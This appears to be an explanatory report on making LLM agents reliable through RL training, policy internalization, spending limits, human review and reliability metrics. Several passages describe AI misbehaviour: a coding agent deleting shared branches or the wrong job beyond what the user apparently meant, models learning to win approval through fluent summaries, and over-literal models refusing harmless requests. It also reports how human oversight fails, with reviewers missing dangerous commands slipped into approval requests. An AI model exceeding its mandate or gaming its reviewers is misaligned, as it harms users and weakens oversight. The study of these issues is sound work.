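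If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This limits how well the method can reduce rare errors. When an agent fails one time in 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a failure, so training seldom provides any information about the remaining errors.

The basic method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the failed return, the training discourages the correct account lookup along with the wrong item number. It also reinforces bad reasoning when a guess happens to be right. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tested this by having two models continue from the reasoning behind answers that had earned full reward. For short, correct answers to hard problems, the continuations reached the right answer as little as 74% of the time on average. Many wrong answers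 contained reasoning that was on the right track. The training signal is even noisier on long tasks, because the same action can come before a success in one attempt and a failure in another. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance of this signal can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Better recovery, but not better single steps

Since the reward covers the whole run, it isn't obvious which part of the agent's behaviour improves. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions a small Qwen model proposed in identical situations before and after GRPO training. It uses two tasks where software can score a single step: FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and a programming task with unit tests.

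Training mainly made the model better at recovering from errors. The trained model proposed the better action in only 43% of situations in the game and 47% in programming. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 66% and 67%. The trained model also succeeded in more of these runs, 51% against 39% in the game and 38.5% against 23% in programming.

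Recovery takes extra turns. With the full ten turns for the programming task, training raised the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeded (pass@8) from 48% to 59%. With a quarter of the turns, it lowered that chance from 34% to 29%. Varying the turn limit during training raised pass@8 to 61% with the full ten turns and 38% with a quarter of them. Pass@8 doesn't measure whether the trained agent succeeds every time.

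Better recovery is very useful for a coding agent that can run its tests and try again, but it does little for actions that can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues warn about such actions because single-step quality on the programming task fell during training while the score for complete runs kept rising.

### Training a written policy into the weights

A company could also train its policy document into the model instead of sending it with every call. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that policy prompts in real applications can reach about 50,000 tokens. Their method replaces the document with a short identifier and trains the model to recall the rules when the identifier appears.

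To produce the training text, a language model writes paraphrases and question-answer pairs for facts, sample responses that demonstrate rules of conduct, and worked cases for conditional rules. With an airline's baggage rules, for example, it takes customers and bookings from the database and calculates how many bags each customer must pay for and the total fee. The model being trained trains on all of this text first, then on complete example runs.

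Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial policies with conditions nested three deep. Qwen3-32B completed 53% of tasks with the policy in its prompt. Without the policy in its prompt, it completed 36% after fine-tuning on 30,000 example runs, and 47% when the training also included the extra text. The older Qwen2.5-32B improved from 1% to 85%, so training can help a lot when a model can't follow the policy from its prompt.

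On τ-bench, which supplied far less training data, the full method raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 27.0% to 28.7% and shortened the input by about a third. These percentages match 31 and 33 of the 115 retail tasks, so the gain was two tasks in a single experiment.

Replacing the policy caused a more serious problem. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-32B new rules, it completed only 5% to 8% of tasks, compared with 53% for the version that had always worked from the prompt. When they changed only part of the policy, the trained model completed at most 25%. Its general ability to follow instructions was almost unchanged, so the trained rules seem to have interfered specifically with their replacements. A policy trained into the weights isn't lost in long sessions or when the context is summarized, but the model may keep following it after the company changes it.

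### Consistency training

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to pick the tool with the familiar name instead of reading tool descriptions, because both approaches earn the same reward as long as the names stay the same. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) give an example in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. AgentLM-7B, a model trained on recorded agent runs, scored 78.9 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. When they renamed the shop's two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", the model's score fell to 5.5.

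Their remedy, published in October 2026, is to penalize an agent during training if it acts differently under two equivalent interfaces. Software first replaces every tool name with a neutral identifier, such as `function_01`, but keeps the description. It then creates a second version with new identifiers, a new order and a worse copy of each tool, such as one whose description calls it deprecated. Because the software made both versions, it knows which tools correspond. It calculates the model's probability of choosing each tool under both interfaces and adds a penalty for the difference to the ordinary training objective. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

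$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \parallel p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing tool $a$ under the first interface and $p'(a)$ is the probability under the second. Suppose an agent picks the return tool 90% of the time and the exchange tool 10% of the time under the first interface, but 60% and 40% under the second. The penalty is then 0.31, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. An agent that always picked the wrong tool under both interfaces would receive no penalty, so it still has to learn which tool is right from the ordinary reward.

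Tajdini and colleagues tested two small Qwen models on function calls. The unfamiliar changes included typing errors, misleading extra tools, and a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool:

| | Original interface | Average under unfamiliar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 63.7% | 33.9% |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 40.6% |
| with GRPO on varied interfaces | 74.0% | 54.2% |
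| with the consistency penalty as well | 74.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| with GRPO | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| with GRPO on varied interfaces | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| with the consistency penalty as well | 85.0% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from neutral names and varied interfaces, and the penalty added only one or two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so such small differences are hard to trust. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward but different random seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of behaviour, so even the direction of the effect changed.

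The results on the longer tasks in τ²-bench are less encouraging. The score of the agent trained with the consistency penalty dropped least when the interface changed, but the agent trained with ordinary GRPO still scored higher on the original interface and under every group of changes.

In WebShop, with the two actions renamed "find" and "press", a version of the training that omitted reinforcement learning raised AgentLM's score from 5.5 to 76.0. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped the original names, so that each suggested the other action, the score was zero with or without the training. They therefore keep an adapter in the harness that gives tools neutral names before the model sees them, so the trained agent still depends on external control.

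Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to make consistency a general training objective. Current methods judge each answer separately, and they argue that some failures become visible only when one compares answers. A model may give a sensible-looking reply to each of two customers, yet decide differently because one of them sounded sure of being entitled to a refund. Their objective therefore scores pairs of related requests $x_1, x_2$ and the answers $y_1, y_2$:

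$$\max_\theta\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures the ordinary performance of the model with weights $\theta$. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight consistency gets. The idea also applies to calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Training can compare "I am 70% sure" with how often the model answers that question correctly over many attempts, although something outside the model has to judge which answers are correct.

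Pres and colleagues note that, under their proposal, a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to be useful, so they keep the term for ordinary performance. Too much consistency could also make a model rigid where the context should change its answer. A model can also be consistently wrong. They cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made test models more inclined to agree with the user, the opposite of its intended effect.

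### The Beer Game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares outside controls and training on a single task, the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain, and each week every firm decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain. The factory orders from a source that never runs out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a firm owes but can't deliver costs $1. An order takes a week to arrive, and the delivery takes another two. Only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

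In the standard game, consumers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight cases a week after that. Human players typically respond to this small increase with swings in orders that grow larger further up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues replaced each player with an agent that sees its own firm's situation and outputs an order quantity.

They then ran the game 30 times with the same model, prompts and consumer demand. In any given week, orders varied little between runs for the retailer, more for the wholesaler, and most for the distributor and factory. The variation also grew as the weeks went by. It remained when consumers bought exactly four cases every week, so it came from the agents' decisions and not from changes in demand.

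A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm's decisions contain random variation with variance $\sigma^2$. The resulting variance in the orders of firm $k$, counting up from the retailer, is at least

$$V_k \ge 2\sigma^2\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\Gamma^m, \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is how strongly a firm adjusts its forecast after each new order, and $\theta$ is how many weeks of expected demand it wants to cover. If $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, then $\Gamma$ is 2.6 and the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's. Each firm mistakes random variation in the orders it receives for a change in demand, and its reaction adds more variation. The model lets orders fall below zero, which can't happen in practice, so it is better at explaining the pattern than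 the exact size of the increase.

### Models, information, prompts and budget limits

Long and colleagues measured the effect of several controls in a 20-week version of the game. The table gives the average total cost for the whole chain:

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Small Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| All firms see current consumer demand | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
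| Reworded objective in the prompt | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |
| Budget limit | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
| Current demand and budget limit | not reported | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |

Long and colleagues call the choice of model the most important factor, and moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. But GPT-4o mini's cost also fell to 2,171, almost the same as GPT-5 mini's without any help, when they gave it five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. Newer models did worse with this information than with current demand alone.

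The new prompt told agents to minimize "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs. It helped GPT-4o mini considerably, but it raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22% and the small Qwen model's by 70%. It lowered Llama's by 15%. These changes, calculated from the costs in the table, contradict Long and colleagues' description of the effect on stronger models as negligible.

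The budget limit is a simple guardrail that stops an agent from ordering more than its remaining funds allow. It mainly prevents panic buying, in which an agent that runs out of stock places a huge order. It helped every model, with savings from 3% for the small Qwen model to 41% for Llama.

### Voting, training and the worst runs

A 25-week version of the game gave small errors more time to build up. Untrained GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 over 30 runs, but its worst run cost 8,644. The small Qwen model was cheaper and steadier, so Long and colleagues used it to compare ways of making agents more reliable. Relative variation here means the standard deviation divided by the average:

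| Small Qwen model | Average cost | Relative variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| GRPO training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

They also tried repeated sampling, in which the model generated 10 or 100 answers for every order and the agent used the most common one. If the variation were just noise from random sampling, the vote should have removed most of it, but orders still varied substantially between runs and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median instead made little difference.

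Long and colleagues conclude that the model had no stable ordering strategy. For example, it overreacted to shortages or ignored beer that was already on its way. When answers share such a flaw, voting among them repeats it. The paper's mathematical model also suggests that voting may reduce the variation in each decision, but the chain amplifies what remains unless voting removes nearly all of it.

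In training, one shared model played all four firms in simulated games with randomly generated demand. GRPO compared each decision with the same firm's decisions in the same week of other games, based on the costs the firm later incurred. After training, no order exceeded 100 cases, even without a budget limit. The test used the standard demand pattern instead of random demand, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to an unfamiliar pattern, although the game and its delays were the same.

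Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information, but their best version of the shared training also based each firm's reward on its own costs. The clearer difference is that the shared model learned from all four positions in the chain.

Relative to the average cost, the budget limit made costs about as consistent as training did, but training produced a lower average and a cheaper worst run. Using both was only slightly better than training alone. Long and colleagues also set the limit at twice the total consumer demand for the whole game, a number that a real company could only forecast. A limit based on a low forecast could stop an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

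The Beer Game also suits reinforcement learning because it has clear success measures, takes little compute to simulate and requires only one decision each week. Only the small Qwen model was trained, and it isn't entirely clear which model that was. The text calls it Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed table for the 20-week game lists the same results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Long and colleagues report that their best agents cut costs by up to 80% relative to human teams. The teams were made up of students, although earlier research found that students and experienced managers perform similarly in this game. A few very bad games raised the human average cost to 3,207. The median cost for the 11 teams was 1,735, lower than untrained GPT-5 mini's, and the best team's cost was 696, close to the best agents' 652.

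### Who can train, and what training can promise

Most companies that deploy agents can't copy this experiment, because the developers of the strongest models generally don't release the weights and few teams tune weights at all. A budget limit works with any model. Training may still suit narrow, repetitive jobs that don't need the strongest model. The trained Qwen model cost about a quarter as much as untrained GPT-5 mini, but this is only modest support for training, since the small Qwen model was already far cheaper before training and GPT-5 mini is no longer a strong model.

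When companies choose a model, they already rely on the behavior trained into it. The developer's post-training largely determines whether a model recovers from errors or pauses before deleting a database, and a company can test for both before it buys. But if no developer has trained a habit, a company can't get it by choosing a different model.

Tuned weights also tie a company to one base model. When a better model comes out, the prompts and gates may need only small changes, but the company has to repeat the training and all the tests. It can reuse the simulator, the example tasks and the scoring software, so the second round should cost less than the first. Changes in policy are harder to deal with, as Liu and colleagues' results show. It makes sense to train habits that will stay useful, such as reading a record before changing it, and to keep rules that may change, such as the refund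 deadline, in a document or a gate.

Training makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Like a prompt, it shifts the model's probabilities. The trained Beer Game agents' worst run still cost 42% more than their average. Defenders of training answer that a rule guarantees only what it specifies. For example, a budget limit prevents an agent from overspending, but the agent can still order too little beer every week.

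Long and colleagues conclude that a company doesn't need both training and a spending limit, because the limit adds so little to a trained model. That seems right for average costs but is less convincing for rare disasters, because 30 games without a disaster are still compatible with a rate of nearly one in ten. A spending limit costs almost nothing to run, and it also applies in games nobody has tested.

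## Limiting autonomy and keeping people in the loop

The spending limit in the Beer Game restricts what the agent can do without changing how it reasons. Some companies restrict the agent's whole job in the same way. They give it a narrow task, let it take only a few steps at a time, and have a person approve anything important. For example, a refund agent could read the order, work out the two sums and draft the message, while an employee issues the refund.

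People who favour limiting agents' autonomy and having people review their work expect every other control to let some errors through. Removing an agent's ability to issue refunds prevents it from issuing wrong ones, and an employee may notice a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for. However, recent measurements of how often reviewers notice mistakes are discouraging.

### What companies did in 2025

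The most detailed evidence on how companies build agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. They focused on the 86 responses that described a system in production or a pilot.

| | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
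| Agent runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| Workflow is fixed in advance | 16 of 20 | interviews |
| Model has had no further training | 14 of 20 | interviews |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Another model checks the outputs | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| Team has no benchmark set | 15 of 20 | interviews |

One of these agents prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model works freely within each stage but can't change the sequence. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such limits, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automated tests. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, which keeps mistakes away from customers and means someone nearby can correct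 them.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability for reliability. This matches what the teams said, but the study can't show that short runs and fixed workflows made these agents succeed, because its main analysis leaves out agents that never reached deployment. Some of those may have had the same restrictions.

The sample is also far from random. Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their professional networks and advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, in an online course and on social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, so some results are based on very few answers. Even in a random sample, 31 answers would give the 74% figure a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Pan and colleagues recommend reading the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed rates for the industry.

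### Write access in 2026

Letting agents change data has since become more common. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* covers a survey that the software company ran with Amplify Partners and Vercel in May and June 2026. Among respondents who used agents, 90% let them change data, up from 52% a year earlier. The other 10% kept their agents read-only. Most respondents (65%) combined write access with a person in the loop, and 25% gave their agents full autonomy. Human approval was the most common control, at 73%.

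The two years are not directly comparable because, as Yaron (2026) points out in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, each year's survey has its own sample, and agent use among respondents roughly doubled in between. The published results also don't include the number of steps agents take, so they can't update Pan and colleagues' 68%. But sampling alone can't easily explain a shift this large. Companies seem to be dropping read-only restrictions much faster than approval requirements.

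Developers tend to require human approval where mistakes could do serious damage. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined public specifications for running coding agents in loops and found that 36% include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive, financial, external or in production.

Larger companies outside the technology industry do something similar. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. The ride-hailing company Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't script every step of the agent's work. Lorica warns that most published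 results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

### Restricting what an agent can reach

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, which was the most common restriction. One agent investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, then leaves the changes to an engineer, so a wrong diagnosis wastes the engineer's time but doesn't break anything.

Three teams used a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can make changes without touching the live system. One of their agents rewrites and tests old code in a mirrored copy, and the changes reach the real project only after software has verified them. Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers have to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

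Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, so the agent shouldn't be able to show someone a colleague's salary, for example. The team found this hard to enforce because the agent could get around the restriction when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Giving an agent its user's permissions also doesn't prevent mistakes that those permissions allow. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents involving its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

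### Choosing what people review

If agents can make changes, a company has to decide which changes a person should review before an agent makes them. The simplest rule is to require approval for anything irreversible. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed also used a second model to score confidence in each response, and sent low-scoring responses to an expert. Experts also checked a random sample of the high-scoring responses to catch errors the second model had missed.

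Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review this kind of sorting requires. They had 16 systems audit 750 medical cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. Suppose the agent keeps a share $c$ of the cases and gets a fraction $a$ of them right, while reviewers resolve a fraction $a_h$ of the others correctly. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

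$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when they set the thresholds, to leave a margin for new cases. By the formula above, either model would have needed review on nearly half the cases if they had been chosen at random.

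Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence predicted success, so a company can't tell from a benchmark score how much review an agent will need. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, which makes it hard to use a confidence threshold to pick out the cases that need review.

In this study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right instead of having clinicians review them. With that assumption, no threshold could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%.

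### How many errors reviewers catch

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

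Anthropic published these figures when it announced that the automated check would replace the requests by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

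Reviewers do better when they are experts who have formed their own opinion. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then judged an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The catch rate rose from 29% when the AI rating was two points off to 55% when it was four points off. The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so the errors they missed often did no damage.

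### Review as volume grows

Attention also falls over a session. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are surely harmless. But users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

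The evidence over months is more ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

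Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to approving agents' code. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The size of the agents' changes also stayed about the same. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation, although experience increases over time, so the two are hard to separate.

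Software practitioners report similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed practitioners and found that 52.3% check the result once the agent has finished, 30.8% review changes step by step, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. These answers evidently overlap. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. Checking only at the end is too late to stop an agent from issuing a wrong refund.

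When reviewers' attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who has already approved three hundred harmless ones and keeps clicking. For a rough calculation using Anthropic's figures, suppose a company requires approval for every action and its tired reviewers catch 5% of the dangerous ones. A filter that passes on only a few requests might miss 40% of the dangerous actions. If the fresher reviewers catch 17% of the dangerous actions they see, they catch about 10% of the total, twice as many as before. That is still very low, so the company would have to improve the reviews as well as reduce their number.

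### Ways to improve review

Some of the damage may build up over years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents likewise wears down the skills it requires. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen.

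Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and interface design. Reviewers can record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which may partly explain why the experts in EduPanel held to their ratings. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present it all at once, so the reviewer sees how the changes fit together. Companies can rotate reviewers and make sure the person approving an output doesn't benefit from its approval. They can also plant known errors to measure how many their reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them on agents.

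Planted errors would also help a company decide when to give an agent more freedom. Because people can't approve every action in a long run, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting the points for human decisions by risk and reversibility, and relaxing them as the agent demonstrates reliability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar advice for each type of action, but would always require approval for irreversible ones. It cites one practitioner's article that proposes dropping approval for an action type once people accept about 95% of requests unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports this threshold. Claude Code users already accept 93% to 97% of requests, so an action type could also meet the threshold because people were approving requests without reading them.

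### Test sets from live use

Reviewers' corrections can also become tests. The interviewed teams that had test sets generally built them in the same way:

1. Experts write a small set of requests with correct answers.
2. The team puts the agent into use and records its interactions.
3. Experts review the records and add useful cases, with the right answer for each.
4. The team runs the agent on the growing set whenever it changes a prompt, a tool or the model.

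If an employee corrects a draft refund that lists the office chair instead of the water bottle, the team can save the conversation, the order and the correct item number as a new test case. Four of the five teams with test sets started from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The fifth had experts write everything from scratch.

Building these test sets can take months: two teams in regulated fields spent that long collecting and labelling data. In insurance work, the company may not learn that an answer was wrong until it loses money or a patient's approval comes late. If reviewers approve outputs hastily, a test set built from those outputs will also count some wrong answers as correct.

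More companies may have test sets than Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed more than 1,300 professionals in late 2025. According to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview*, 52.4% of them ran tests against known answers and 89% had tools for monitoring agents in use. LangChain sells tools for building and monitoring agents, so its respondents probably use such tools more than most developers do.

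### Why a model upgrade can break an agent

Test sets matter most when the model changes. As a team develops an agent, it gradually fits the prompts, harness and tests to one model's behavior. A prompt may repeat a warning four times because the old model tended not to follow it, and a model that follows instructions more closely might then refuse harmless requests. In the Beer Game, rewording the objective in the same way helped one model but raised another's costs. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, whose agent assists with software development, kept older models running beside newer ones because upgrades could break its workflows.

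Under Chatrath and colleagues' procedure, a company that changes only its reliability target can use existing records to recalculate how much review it needs. If it changes the model, the harness or the tools, it has to run the cases again, because the old results came from a different agent.

Tests also help people judge smaller updates. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software-engineering students decided whether changes to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. They took a median of 95 seconds per case when they saw only the change. When they also saw automatically generated tests, the median was 61 seconds and they agreed with each other more often.

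### Oversight as a lasting choice

Pan and colleagues suggest that human review could last as a deliberate part of an agent's design. Many of the agents they studied support specialists, such as nurses handling insurance approvals, who have knowledge that the company can't easily turn into rules or tests. Critics of human review see it as a temporary fix that better models will make unnecessary.

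Mitchell and colleagues add that agents flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will always fail some of the time. They also doubt that training on human approval can replace oversight. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident, fluent summaries, and a model trained on their approvals may learn to produce more such summaries.

The worst catch rates come from people who approve a stream of small requests, so they are poor evidence about arrangements like Duke Energy's, where the agent prepares material and an engineer decides. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may only reflect a preference for a different approach, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. Engineers still need to be able to do the work themselves to make these decisions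 well, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do it without AI.

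## How reliable are current agents, and do better models fix it?

Many of the controls described so far make up for mistakes that a future model may not make. If an agent got every refund right, nobody would need to read its drafts or break long requests into small steps for it. People who expect models to become that reliable see much external control as temporary, and would rather wait for the next model than spend months building controls for the current one.

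Recent progress gives them good reasons. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from having trouble winning the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty within six months. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes that it still falls well behind people in some areas, but that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain these gaps.

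The opposing view is that an agent can succeed more often and still be hard to depend on. A company also needs to know which requests will fail and how much damage the failures will do, and the average success rate measures neither. Rabanser and colleagues designed their twelve metrics to measure these things separately.

### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took their four headings from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

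| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
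| | Environment | The same, when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompts | The same, when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence is to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs that break no rule |
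| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are |

For outcome consistency, the agent runs every task several times. If it succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs of one task, that task's score is

$$c = (2p - 1)^2$$

and the metric is the average score over all tasks.

An agent that gets the water-bottle return right in four of five runs scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ on that task. Three out of five gives 0.04. Five out of five and zero out of five both give 1, because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds.

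For calibration, the agent states its confidence after each run. Software sorts the $N$ results into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ in each bin of $n_b$ results with the success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert$$

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and completes 75% of them, then states 60% confidence on another 40 and completes half. Its calibration is $1 - (0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10) = 0.87$. A company can't use calibration alone to decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong results. The discrimination metric measures how well an agent's confidence separates the two.

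The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Here $1 - S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of runs with a violation, and $1 - S_{\text{harm}}$ is the average severity of those violations, counting 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If 4 of 100 runs have a high-severity violation, the score is $1 - 0.04 \times 1 = 0.96$. Sixteen runs with low-severity violations also give 0.96, though most companies would much prefer those. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster. The overall score is the mean of the other three dimensions, using the Brier score for predictability.

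### Fifteen models over 24 months

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used GAIA, which has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and the airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

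Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Further runs reworded the instructions, injected tool faults with 20% probability, or changed the names and formats in the tools. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and recent models broke far fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the judge checked for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

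Consistency improved much less. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt under the same conditions, and even the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely on GAIA, and most models' costs became less predictable on the harder tasks.

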